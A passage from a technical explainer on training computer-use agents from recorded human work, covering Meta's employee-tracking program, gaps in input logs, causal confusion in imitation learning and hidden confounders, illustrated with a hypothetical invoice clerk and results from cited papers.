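The experiment can't show that the input log is the most valuable part of a recording. Removing the key logs also removed the captions and click markers that the software had drawn on the screenshots, while the list of actions remained, including information about keyboard input. The paper warns that the comparison doesn't isolate the log's contribution. Skills written from only the raw video did worse than skills written from all the evidence, but that condition removed the accessibility data and selected screenshots along with the input events. A cleaner test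 would delete only the keyboard events, from both the log and the list of actions.

*Work2Skill* also documents some of its recorder's limits. By default, the recorder does not capture every keystroke and only summarizes ordinary typing. It takes screenshots around recognized hotkeys but can reject one if the screen has changed too little, so the list of actions may include a copy command with no screenshot of its own.

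### Meta logs its employees' work

People doing their ordinary jobs should be more typical demonstrators than teachers or paid annotators. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional snapshots of the screen, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). An internal memo described the program, the Model Capability Initiative, as a way to improve Meta's models at things they did badly, including using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

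If the snapshots were as infrequent as "occasional" suggests, this data records the employee's actions but misses much of what they were looking at, which is the opposite weakness to a YouTube tutorial's. A click at a certain position teaches an agent little unless a screenshot shows what was there. Meta hasn't published the interval between snapshots. If it were 30 seconds, the clerk could copy the invoice number, switch windows and paste it between two snapshots.

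Meta employees initially could not opt out. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that employees objected that the software could capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that some feared they were training their own replacements. Meta was planning to lay off 10% of its workforce at the time. The company said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would use the data only to train models. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, said European law would probably prohibit it.

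In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes and allowed some to request exemptions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). The protests continued, and more than 1,800 people eventually signed a petition to end the program.

Outlook Business, citing Reuters, reports that Meta discovered on June 18 that other employees could access the collected data, and that a first patch failed to fix the flaw. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that a security notice described exposed data in 45,000 database tables, including "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data". Meta suspended the program on June 22 and said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly.

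The program was still suspended in mid-September. According to Business Standard, Meta has indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned, and it hasn't said whether it trained any models on the data.

### Gaps made by privacy protections

Pausing a recording protects the employee but can omit actions that later steps depend on. Suppose the clerk pauses the software to open a bank's website, copies an account number there, resumes recording and pastes the number into a form. The log contains the paste but not the copy. If the training data joins the recordings from before and after the pause, the agent trains on an example of pasting a number with no visible source. Marking the gap would let developers leave the affected actions out of the loss.

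Meta's program ran only on a designated list of work apps and websites, The Next Web reports, so a copy made in an unlisted program would also be missing.

These gaps aren't random, because people pause recording when they handle passwords, salaries or medical details. An agent trained on such data therefore has fewer examples of work that requires particular care. OpenCUA's privacy protections have a similar effect, because annotators could inspect each recording before uploading it and reviewers rejected whole tasks that contained private information.

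Hiding the sensitive text is less drastic but can produce false labels. If the software replaces the clerk's approval code with "REDACTED" in the log, and nobody excludes that step from training, the agent may learn to type "REDACTED" into the form.

### What an input log leaves out

Even a log with no pauses would leave out part of what the clerk did. The table shows what it should contain.

| What the clerk did | In the log | Not in the log |
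|---|---|---|
| Ctrl+C | The keys and their times | The copied text |
| F8 macro | F8, and perhaps the inserted characters | The rule that F8 stands for this address |
| Approval code from the phone | All six digits | The text message |
| Ctrl+S | The keys and their times | Whether the program saved the file |

These entries, and the cases below, are inferences from how computers handle input, except where they concern *Work2Skill*.

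Suppose a demonstrator presses F8 to run a *macro* that types forty characters. If the macro is stored in the keyboard itself, the computer receives forty ordinary key presses, and only their even timing suggests that nobody typed them. If a program on the computer runs the macro, the log may contain the F8 key press, the inserted characters or both, depending on how the recorder captures input.

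Password fields can block other programs from reading the keys. The log might then be empty even though the video shows eight dots appearing as the demonstrator types. An agent shouldn't learn the password, but it does need to learn that a login step belongs there.

With a *remote desktop*, the demonstrator controls one computer from another. A log on the local computer shows which keys were pressed but not which computer responded. Alt+Tab, for example, might switch windows on either one. *Work2Skill* partly addresses this by recording the input and screen on the local computer while a second program on the remote computer collects details of the buttons and menus. It won't start if the two computers' clocks differ by more than two seconds, but a smaller difference could still attach the wrong button's name to a click.

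A keystroke record shows that the user pressed Ctrl+V, but not what they pasted. The pasted text usually appears on the screen, but it may not if the user pastes 300 rows into a spreadsheet, or picks an older item from a clipboard manager and pastes it into a hidden field. Recording the clipboard's contents would capture the missing text, but it would also capture every password that someone copies from a password manager.

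A more detailed log won't help with anything that happens away from the computer, such as the text message with the approval code, but asking the demonstrator might. When HILC finds two speaker icons that look alike, it prompts the user to point out something nearby that tells them apart. A recorder could similarly prompt the clerk for the source of six typed digits that hadn't appeared on the screen earlier. This would work for paid annotators and employees, but the makers of most web tutorials aren't available to answer.

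## Causal confusion: agents that follow the wrong cue

An agent can learn to tie an action to a cue the demonstrator ignored, even when the input log is complete. Missing action labels make this causal confusion more likely because they leave less evidence about which cue the demonstrator used.

### The brake light

The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two models learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A's input shows the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Model B's input shows the same view with the dashboard covered. Both models predict the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only B drives well on the road. Model A has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light doesn't come on until someone brakes.

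Model A did worse although it had more information. To test whether this happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues added a similar cue to five standard tasks, three of them Atari games. In the games, they drew a symbol for the previous action on every frame. Policies trained on these frames either needed many more demonstrations to match policies trained on the normal frames or never caught up. In Pong, the symbol made the policy better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but worse at playing.

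*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with human demonstrators on 15 Atari games. These are some of the average scores from ordinary behavior cloning.

| Game | Normal frames | Previous action drawn on the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 8,646 | 3,597 |
| Demon Attack | 734 | 263 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,959 | 1,435 |
| Enduro | 319 | 291 |
| Freeway | 22.4 | 22.1 |

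Scores fell in all 15 games, by a median of 26%. A keystroke overlay that isn't covered up could mislead a policy in the same way if its captions stay on screen after each key press.

The misleading cue can also be an ordinary part of the screen. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) found in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that a Pong policy relied on the score at the top of the screen. It played badly whether the score was visible or covered. A policy trained with the score covered could play in either condition.

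### Why better predictions can mean worse behavior

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The experiment compared two policies, only one of which had the car's past positions in its input.

| Input | Prediction error on new recordings | Distance driven | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 |
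| Without past positions | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 |

The policy with the lower prediction error drove about half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions. The two measurements are averages over different situations:

recorded error = average of ℓ(π(o), a) over the frames o that the *demonstrator* reached,

live error = average of ℓ(π(o), a) over the frames o that the *policy* reaches,

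where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction and a is what the demonstrator would do. In a recording, the driver has already braked, so the light is on at the right time. On the road, the light depends on what the policy itself did a moment earlier.

Suppose an obstacle is in view for 20 frames out of 100, and the brake light comes on one frame after the driver brakes. A policy that follows the light is wrong in the first frame with the obstacle and in the first frame after it has gone, so it gets 98% of the frames right. Another policy, which detects obstacles, gets 95% right. The first policy scores higher on the recorded test, but it would drive into the obstacle.

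Causally confused agents typically combine low error on recordings with poor live performance, according to *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023). *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that one earlier paper instead blamed the change in situations caused by feedback from the policy's own actions. Under either explanation, low error on recordings is weak evidence that an agent will work.

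### Trying out the candidate causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy treats each set of cues as a guess about what caused the expert's actions.

1. A network compresses each frame into a few separate features, 30 of them in Pong.
2. A single policy trains with random subsets of the features blanked out, so it can later act on any subset. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, or about a billion for Pong.
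3. The method tries out subsets. It can let the policy act and compare scores, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to the most disagreement.
4. A regression estimates from these trials how much each feature helps, so the method doesn't have to try every subset.

Letting the policy act revealed the true causes within tens of attempts on two simple control tasks, and it recovered the performance lost to the added symbol on Pong and another Atari game. Asking the expert helped on the control tasks but not on the Atari games. According to de Haan and colleagues, this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for the score.

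The recordings alone weren't enough to distinguish the true causes of the expert's actions from an irrelevant cue. In the task of driving a car up a hill, the two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the irrelevant cue shared 0.65. A standard causal test measures how much information each feature adds about the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. All three added less than 0.03 bits, and the irrelevant cue added the most.

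Park and colleagues tested a version of the method that couldn't act in the games, using 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the frame. It averaged 71.7%, compared with 73.2% for plain behavior cloning, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human's score. Their own method averaged 105.6% without any live trials. It hides whole objects at random during training so that the policy can't depend on any one of them. Making a policy rely on everything visible is therefore a useful precaution, though it can't reveal a cause that isn't visible.

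### Repeating the previous action

A policy can also be misled by its own recent behavior. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. For example, suppose a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action gets every frame of the recording right except the one in which the driver sets off, but on the road it would never set off at all.

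Researchers expect causal confusion when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from its input. To test this, they cloned policies for six simulated robots, giving each policy the last two observations, and measured how well a separate network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions. The clones were more predictable than the experts on all six robots. For a simulated humanoid, the error in predicting the clone was about a fortieth of the error in predicting the expert. More predictable clones also tended to earn less reward, and some of the simulated cheetahs never started moving.

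Long runs of "no action" in screen recordings can teach an agent to repeat its previous action. If a clerk reads an email for 30 seconds and then clicks, a recording at 20 frames a second has about 600 frames of "no action" before the click. Repeating the previous action is wrong only at the click and in the frame after it. The idle Minecraft policies that Baker and colleagues saw before they removed null actions fit this pattern. Systems that label every frame have to deal with these runs, but VideoAgentTrek's data don't contain them because it lists only events.

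ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a keyboard-and-mouse agent trained mostly on games, along with some desktop and web tasks. More than 90% of the actions in its game recordings repeat the previous one. Its developers object to deleting all the null actions, because waiting is sometimes the right thing to do. They instead reduce the weight of repeats in the training loss:

L = −Σ_t ω_t log π(a_t | history), with ω_t = (1/2)^(k−1),

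where k counts how many times in a row the action has occurred. The first "no action" has a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/4, so a pause of any length counts for less than two ordinary steps.

| Training loss | Accuracy on all steps | Accuracy on non-repeated steps | Success in Minecraft menus | Success in Minecraft combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59% | 12% | 37.8% | 14.5% |
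| Reduced weight for repeats | 47% | 39% | 42.3% | 22.2% |

The agent with the lower overall accuracy did better in live play, much as the driving policies did. It also finished the menu tasks in an average of 164 steps, compared with 244 for the other agent.

The weighting would also reduce the harm from mislabeled invisible steps. Suppose an inverse dynamics model (IDM) labels the clerk's copy "no action" in the tenth frame of a pause. That false label has a weight of only 1/512, so it does little to train the agent not to copy. But the agent still gets no example of copying. If a log records the copy, the copy interrupts the run of "no action" labels and gets full weight.

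Logging delays can also create a wrong cue. The *Game-TARS* team found that small delays in its recorder made the logged actions lag behind the frames, so the frame paired with a key press could already show the key's effect. A policy trained on such pairs learns to infer actions from their effects, as an IDM does, but in live use it must act before the effect appears. The team corrected the timing by matching the logged mouse movements to the cursor's position in the video. Labels that an IDM places a frame or two late would cause the same problem.

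### The stale clipboard

The clerk's copy and paste provide a hypothetical example of how a missing label can lead to causal confusion. The clerk enters 100 invoices and copies every number with Ctrl+C, but the IDM misses all of the copies. Each record then has five steps: select the number, switch to the accounting program, click the number field (which highlights it), paste, and save. In the records, a paste follows every time a field is highlighted after a window change, so the policy learns to paste when it sees that combination.

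The clerk had another reason to paste, which was that the right number was on the clipboard.

| Field highlighted | Right number on the clipboard | What the clerk would do | Occurs in the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Paste | Always |
| Yes | No | Go back and copy the number | Never |

The frames don't show the clipboard. The list of earlier actions could have made up for this, but the copy action is missing from it. With this input, the highlighted field is the best predictor of a paste, so a better learning algorithm wouldn't find a better rule.

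On new recordings from the same clerk, the policy looks perfect because it gets all 500 labels right. Whenever a frame shows the highlighted field, the policy predicts a paste, which matches the label. The next frame shows the right number in the field because the clerk did copy it. Even if scored against a complete log, the policy would miss only the copy, which is one step in six, and score 83%.

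In live use, the agent pastes whatever was on the clipboard before it started. Since it never copies anything, the clipboard never changes, and all 100 invoices get the same text. The field still goes from highlighted to filled, as it did in training, so the agent saves the form. It would detect the mistake only if it had learned to compare the number in the form with the one in the email, and the recordings provide little training signal for that because the two always matched.

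Even with complete labels, the policy might learn to use the highlighted field as its cue to paste, since the field and the earlier copy predict the paste equally well. This would usually do no harm, because the agent would also have learned to copy after selecting. The wrong cue would matter only if the copy failed or the user had copied something else in the meantime.

Varying the starting situation could separate the two cues. Pfrommer and colleagues use different initial states to identify which features a policy should ignore, without asking an expert, although they tested this only on two simple control tasks. In the office, a developer could begin some logged sessions with the number field already highlighted and an old number on the clipboard. The clerk would still go to the email first, so the recordings would show that a highlighted field is not enough reason to paste.

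### Using the demonstrator's gaze

People tend to look at what matters for their next action, so an eye tracker can help identify the right cue. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded players' gaze during 1,160 minutes of Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They used the gaze data to make a mask for each frame, bright where the person was looking and dark elsewhere. The mask also includes gaze from nearby frames, with less weight, because people remember what they have just looked at and look ahead to what they will need.

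The training loss is

L = L_BC + λ L_gaze,

where L_BC is the ordinary behavior-cloning loss, L_gaze measures how far the network's internal activity differs from the mask, and λ sets the balance between them. The agent needs the eye tracker only during training.

Averaged over the 15 games, the method scored 13.0% higher than behavior cloning on normal frames and 27.1% higher on frames with a symbol showing the previous action. Each result comes from eight trained policies with 100 test runs each. The larger gain with the symbol suggests that the gaze data steered the policies away from it, but much of the drop in scores caused by the symbol remained. In Qbert with the symbol, the score rose from 3,597 with behavior cloning to 5,840 with the method, still well below the 8,646 that behavior cloning reached without the symbol. In the driving simulator, the method improved on behavior cloning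 by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

Gaze probably wouldn't prevent the stale paste. The clerk looks at the number field before pasting into it, so the mask would be brightest on the misleading cue, and the clerk can't look at the clipboard because it isn't on the screen. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also state that their method doesn't address the copycat problem. Gaze may be more useful as a warning that a recording is missing information. The players in their study had to keep looking at the monitor, but in an office, a glance away just before someone types six digits would suggest that the digits came from somewhere else. Web tutorials have no gaze data.

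### Do more data and larger models help?

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* that scale is a practical way to address some causal confusion. They recorded more than 8,300 hours of people playing 3D games with a keyboard and mouse, and trained policies with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

They began with a small version of the brake-light problem. The input says whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and it includes three random numbers as distractions. Training used only correct driving. They measured

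c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on),

which is higher the more the network relies on the obstacle instead of the light. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, although it could have represented the right rule. All the networks with hidden layers came close to the right rule, and deeper ones got there faster.

Their data make this possible, because they include the moments when the two cues disagree.

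| Obstacle | Brake light | Correct action | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Off | Brake | First step with an obstacle |
| Yes | On | Brake | Later steps with the obstacle |
| No | On | Don't brake | First step after the obstacle has gone |
| No | Off | Don't brake | The rest of the time |

The network can learn to ignore the light only from the cases in the first and third rows. These cases are rare, so a small dataset may contain too few of them.

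In real games, nobody can list the true causes, so Yue and colleagues measured causal confusion indirectly. They replaced some frames in a policy's input with frames from other scenes in the same game, kept the list of past actions unchanged, and measured how much the policy's predictions changed. If a policy mainly repeats its past actions, its predictions should hardly change. The measured change rose with model size and the amount of data, except when there were only 30 million frames, about 6% of the total. This is good evidence that scale reduces the copycat problem. The team even kept past actions in the input, because the agent played more like a person with them.

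The measure doesn't show which part of a frame a policy relies on. A brake light is part of the frame, so a policy that followed the light and ignored the road would also react strongly to swapped frames. The measure also kept rising after models had begun to overfit, which Yue and colleagues take as a sign that relying on the image doesn't always mean generalizing well.

Some of their other results are also a reason for caution. In one level of the game Quake, players have to press three red buttons to open a door. Without a written instruction, the agent never pressed all three. The team attributes this to the fact that skipping a button changes the recorded behavior only slightly, so imitation puts little emphasis on it. Adding the instruction "press the red button" raised the success rate substantially. A copy shortcut is as brief and necessary as a button press, so telling the agent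 to copy the number might also help, provided it has already learned the shortcut.

The team also pretrained a 600-million-parameter policy on IDM-labeled videos, about ten times as much footage as they had recorded. This policy predicted players' actions much better than one trained only on the logged recordings. But in blind comparisons, evaluators from the team showed no significant preference for its play. The team suspects that unrelated videos taught it movements that didn't suit the game.

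For causes absent from the recording, the argument for scale is much weaker. A million invoices recorded like the clerk's would contain a million pastes into a highlighted field and still no labeled copy. The curve that Yue and colleagues fitted to their largest model's error has the form

L(D) = L∞ + (D_c / D)^α,

where D is the amount of data and L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. They estimate L∞ at 1.111 on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction. The remainder could include causes missing from the input as well as players' arbitrary choices, and the fit can't separate them. Hidden confounders, unrecorded factors that influenced both the demonstrator's actions and what followed, would be part of it too.

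A larger collection might still help indirectly. Some people paste the wrong thing, notice, undo the paste and go back to the source to copy the right text. Those recordings show that a highlighted field isn't always enough, and an agent could learn from them to check the result, even if the IDM misses the second copy too. Corrections during live use would provide such examples more reliably. Yue and colleagues had people take over when their agent got stuck and trained on those people's actions, although these made up less than 1% of the data.

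Guo and colleagues call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem" and give a case that more data can't fix. They add a small correction module to a robot's existing policy. The module learns the difference between a human operator's action and the policy's own, d = a_human − a_policy. They prove that if the module also receives a_policy as input, learning d is equivalent to learning a_human from scratch. The module can cancel the policy's action by copying it from the input with the sign reversed, so the policy's skill goes unused. They avoid this by leaving a_policy out of the input.

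### Evidence from computer-use agents

No published experiment appears to test causal confusion directly in a computer-use agent by changing a suspected cue and measuring the effect on the agent's actions. *Game-TARS* comes closest, since its agent also trained on desktop tasks, but the "GUI" tasks in its comparison involve Minecraft menus.

Studies of agents' errors don't isolate causal confusion either. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) sorts failures into misunderstanding the task, misreading the screen, overlooking operations that aren't visible, and clicking in the wrong place. A stale paste could fall under the first or the third, and a reader couldn't tell from the category that a highlighted field had triggered it.

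*Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) addresses a related weakness in agents cloned from successful demonstrations, which get no training in the situations their own mistakes lead to. Its method lets an agent act for several steps, then creates training examples from the state it reaches. This could produce the missing case of a highlighted field with the wrong number on the clipboard, but only if the person or model writing the next step detects that the number is wrong.

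*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) argues that agents trained on demonstrations carry out fixed sequences and can't recover when the interface changes. It recommends taking a new screenshot after every action and comparing it with the expected result. On the clerk's form, this comparison would catch a stale paste only if the expected result included the invoice number itself, because a stale paste would pass a check that the field is no longer empty.

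## Demonstrators who knew something the recording does not show

An agent can fail even when every action in its training data is labeled correctly, because the demonstrator's reason for an action may never have appeared on the screen. The simplest case is a clerk entering an approval code that appears only on a phone.

### The invented code

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove what a policy learns in this situation. Let s be everything the demonstrator had to go on, and o the part of it that the policy receives. The best cloned policy is

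π(a | o) = the average of π_demonstrator(a | s) over every s that looks like o.

The policy averages over whatever only the demonstrator knew. Across thousands of invoices, each digit appears about equally often in each position of the six-digit code, so the policy gives each one a probability of about 10%. If it samples its actions from these probabilities, it types a random code. If it always takes the most probable action, chance patterns in the training data determine the digits, and it may type the same code into every form.

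The clerk always had the code, so no recording shows anyone leaving the field empty or asking for help. If the program rejects the code the agent invents, the agent is in a situation that no recording covers. The program doesn't check some other fields, so if the clerk copied an order number from a sheet of paper on the desk, the agent invents one and the false number goes into the accounts.

Written rationales like VideoAgentTrek's could hide this problem, as they could hide a missed copy. The rationale for this step would probably be something like "I'll enter the approval code I received," and the agent would learn to write that even when it hasn't received a code.

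Demonstrators who already know a fact also never show how to find it out. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. A student that sees only one step ahead should pick a direction, walk to the end and turn back if the goal isn't there. A student trained to copy the teacher instead goes left or right at random at every step. If it starts ten steps from each end, it needs 81 steps on average to get close enough to see one, compared with nine for a student that keeps going in one direction.

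### The missing phone call

Suppose the clerk phones the supplier whenever an invoice gives new bank details, in case the invoice is fake. In 100 such cases, the screen looks the same each time. In 95 of them, the supplier confirms the details and the clerk clicks Approve. In the other five, the invoice is fake and the clerk clicks Reject.

A cloned policy approves with a probability of 95%. If it always takes the most probable action, it approves all 100 invoices, including the five fakes, and still matches the clerk's recorded action 95% of the time. If it instead samples its actions at that probability, it rejects an average of five invoices in 100 regardless of which are fake, so it catches about one fake in every 400 invoices. A wrong code usually produces an error message, but a missing phone call may go unnoticed until the real supplier asks for its money.

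The call leaves a pause of several minutes in the recording, but a list of events like VideoAgentTrek's would omit the pause, and deleting null actions would remove it. A system that kept the pause could train the agent to wait four minutes and then approve.

The recordings also make approval look safer than it is. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) built a similar case in Pong. They recorded a skilled player, then masked the part of the screen that showed the opponent. The player tended to aim for the center only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so center shots look better in the masked recordings than they are. Agents trained on these recordings with standard methods never played well, and using the recordings made them learn worse than practicing on the masked game alone.

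Li and colleagues' own method assumes the worst about whatever the demonstrator didn't do. For a single decision, it scores an action as

P(action) × average recorded result + P(other actions) × worst possible result,

where P is how often the demonstrator took the action in that situation. It beat the standard method in all twelve Atari games they tested, but it needs a recorded score for every step, which screen recordings lack.

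The method would also fail on the invoices. Suppose paying a real invoice scores 1, rejecting any invoice scores 0, and paying a fake one scores −100. The method then values approving at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) = −4.05 and rejecting at 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × (−100) = −95. It therefore approves every invoice, although rejecting them all would actually score 0. The method is cautious about actions that demonstrators seldom took, but here the dangerous action is the one they usually took.

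### When a guess counts as evidence

A cloned policy can become more confident in a guess after acting on it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) explains why. In its smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always holds the prize. When the model picks a box at random, it predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, although the real chance is 50%.

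The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because it depended on where the prize was. The model's own choice doesn't depend on that, so it is no evidence at all. Let u be the hidden fact and a the action. For an action by someone who knew u, Bayes' rule gives

p(u | a) = p(a | u) × p(u) / p(a).

For an action that the agent chose without knowing u, the right answer is

p(u | do(a)) = p(u).

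Using p(u | a) is called conditioning on the action. The "do" in the other formula marks an intervention, which is an action set from outside the process that produced the recordings. An intervention can change what happens next, but it is not evidence about what was already true.

In an invented example, a manager texts a clerk whether to book the day's invoices to account A or account B, and the clerk picks the right one 90% of the time. The accounting program shows a warning for 75% of wrong bookings and 25% of right ones. An agent that never gets the message happens to choose A three times and gets a warning each time.

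| Event | Probability that A is right, conditioning on the agent's choices | Probability that A is right, treating them as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| Chooses A | 90% | 50% |
| Warning | 75% | 25% |
| Chooses A again | 96% | 25% |
| Warning | 90% | 10% |
| Chooses A again | 99% | 10% |
| Warning | 96% | 4% |

When the agent conditions on its own choices, each choice of A multiplies the odds on A by nine (0.9/0.1), but each warning divides them by only three (0.75/0.25). After three warnings against A, the agent is almost certain that A is right.

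The agent would have learned better from a less accurate clerk. If the clerk had been right only 70% of the time, each choice would have multiplied the odds by 2.3, and the warnings would eventually have outweighed the choices. With two accounts, the agent can get stuck on its first guess whenever the clerk's error rate is lower than the program's.

Ortega and colleagues ran a version with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. The model that conditioned on its own choices settled on a wrong machine in two of its three 20-round runs. The model that treated its choices as interventions was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of each run.

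An agent can learn to treat its actions as interventions if an expert who knows the hidden fact is present during training. The agent acts, the expert reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability of the expert's action while the task continues from the agent's action. A recording can't replace the expert, because if the clerk chose B and the agent chooses A, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with A probably comes from a day when A was right. Collecting more recordings doesn't fix this. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

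The problem disappears when the fact the demonstrator knew is also visible on the screen. If the manager's message is open in a window, for example, the agent doesn't need to infer anything from its own choices.

### Learning the hidden fact from feedback

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied tasks in which feedback, like the program's warnings, gradually reveals what the demonstrator knew. In their first task, the agent repeatedly chooses among five options, one of which is right for the whole episode. After each choice, the agent gets an unreliable signal of whether that choice was right.

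They compared a policy that treats its past actions as the expert's, as behavior cloning does, with one that treats them as its own. At some error rates, the first policy repeated its initial random choice for 2,000 steps and was right in only one episode in five. A small change in the expert's or the signal's error rate could turn success into failure. The second policy matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information.

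The team then tested trained policies on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. For a "cheetah", the expert knew the target, while the learner found out only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. For an "ant", the learner received the target after 200 steps. Behavior cloning performed worse on both robots when it was given the last five observations and actions, even though this history helps to reveal the target. The team compared it with DAgger, in which the agent acts and the expert labels the situations that the agent reaches. DAgger's performance did not drop sharply when it was given the same history, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better than without the history.

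When an agent practises this way, its training data include its own mistakes, the feedback on them and the correct actions. It can therefore learn to change course after negative feedback. In a recording used for cloning, the demonstrator's earlier actions are nearly always right, so predicting that the demonstrator will repeat them works well.

Swamy and colleagues prove that, over a long task, an agent trained by practice falls short of the expert by at most ε × H per step on average. Here ε is the agent's remaining error in matching the expert late in the task, and H measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. The corresponding limit for behavior cloning adds up all the errors, including the early ones. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the agent can eventually infer the hidden fact from feedback and mistakes are easy to undo. Office work often fails to meet at least one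 of these conditions.

| What only the clerk knew | Feedback | Can the agent undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The account to use | A warning that is right three times in four | Yes, by changing the booking |
| The approval code | "Wrong code", which rules out one code in a million | Yes, until the program locks the form |
| The supplier's answer on the phone | None for weeks | Seldom, once the money has gone |

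Practice should help with the account. With three attempts at the code, the agent's chance of success is still only three in a million.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested a game similar to the approval code case. A padlock has 15 switches. The first ten settings of its code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The experts in the training data always know the whole code, while the model can learn only the fixed part. After training on the experts' games, the model opened the lock 16.3% of the time but strongly overestimated its chances.

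The team then trained the model further on games it had played itself, with failures marked as failures. Its success rate was almost unchanged at 17.1%, but a measure of the gap between its predicted and real chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model still lacked the random part of the code, but its predictions now accounted for that. This would be valuable in a computer-use agent, because an agent that predicts failure has a reason to ask for the code, as long as asking is one of its available actions.

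### When cloning is enough

Some off-screen reasons are harmless. If the clerk uses the mouse all day because of a sore wrist, an agent that copies the mouse clicks still enters the invoices correctly. The approval code, by contrast, is a hidden confounder because the text message determines both what the clerk types and whether the program accepts it.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) turn this distinction into an exact condition in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. They start from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects. A policy is guaranteed to match the demonstrator's results if and only if it has a set of inputs Z such that, given Z, the only connection between the demonstrator's action and the outcome is the effect of the action itself. This means the visible inputs must account for every hidden influence that the action and the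 outcome share.

The sore wrist passes this test because it affects the choice of mouse or keyboard but not the accounts. The phone call fails because what the supplier says, and so which button the clerk clicks, depends on whether the invoice is real. Whether the invoice is real also affects whether payment is a mistake, and nothing on the screen accounts for this link between the clerk's click and whether paying is a mistake.

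Zhang and colleagues give the example of a driver filmed by a drone that can't see the tail lights of the car ahead. In the simplest version, every quantity is 0 or 1 and the driver always scores 1. A policy that exactly matches the frequencies of the driver's recorded choices scores 0.5 on average, the same as flipping a coin.

Giving a policy more inputs can make it imitate the demonstrator less accurately. In another version of the driving task, the hidden tail light no longer affects the outcome directly, and the drone also films a car on the left. That car brakes either because of the tail light or because of the weather, and the weather affects the outcome. Once the policy takes the car's braking into account, the two causes become linked, because if the car brakes in fine weather, the tail light was probably on. A policy that ignored the car on the left reproduced the driver's results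 almost exactly, with a distance of 0.002 between the two sets of results, compared with 0.29 for a policy that used every input.

The condition covers every environment that fits the diagram. In a particular environment, the recorded frequencies sometimes make imitation possible even when the condition fails. If the action affects the outcome only through a visible result, a developer can look for a policy that produces this result as often as the demonstrator did. This doesn't work for the approval code, because no policy without the code can produce "Code accepted" as often as the clerk did.

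*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to tasks with many actions in a row, where the demonstrator and the policy may have different information at each step. In its example, a driver reacts to a car horn, but the dataset has only pictures and no sound.

### A maze with a misleading compass

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tested these ideas on tasks of 1,000 to 2,000 steps. A simulated ant with eight joints has to cross a maze while an invisible wind pushes it. The expert knows which way the ant is facing. The learner has a compass instead, and the wind disturbs its reading.

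In the team's assumed diagram, the ant's orientation affects both the expert's action and the compass. The wind affects the compass and the ant's chance of reaching the goal. The compass reading affects nothing, so no arrow leaves it. The diagram implies that the policy should use the ant's position, joint angles and speeds but ignore the compass. A second robot, a humanoid with 21 joints, has the same problem, with ground tremors in place of the wind and a vibration sensor in place of the compass.

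The team changed the wind and the tremors after training. The table shows how often each agent then reached the goal. The "causal" versions leave out the compass or the vibration sensor.

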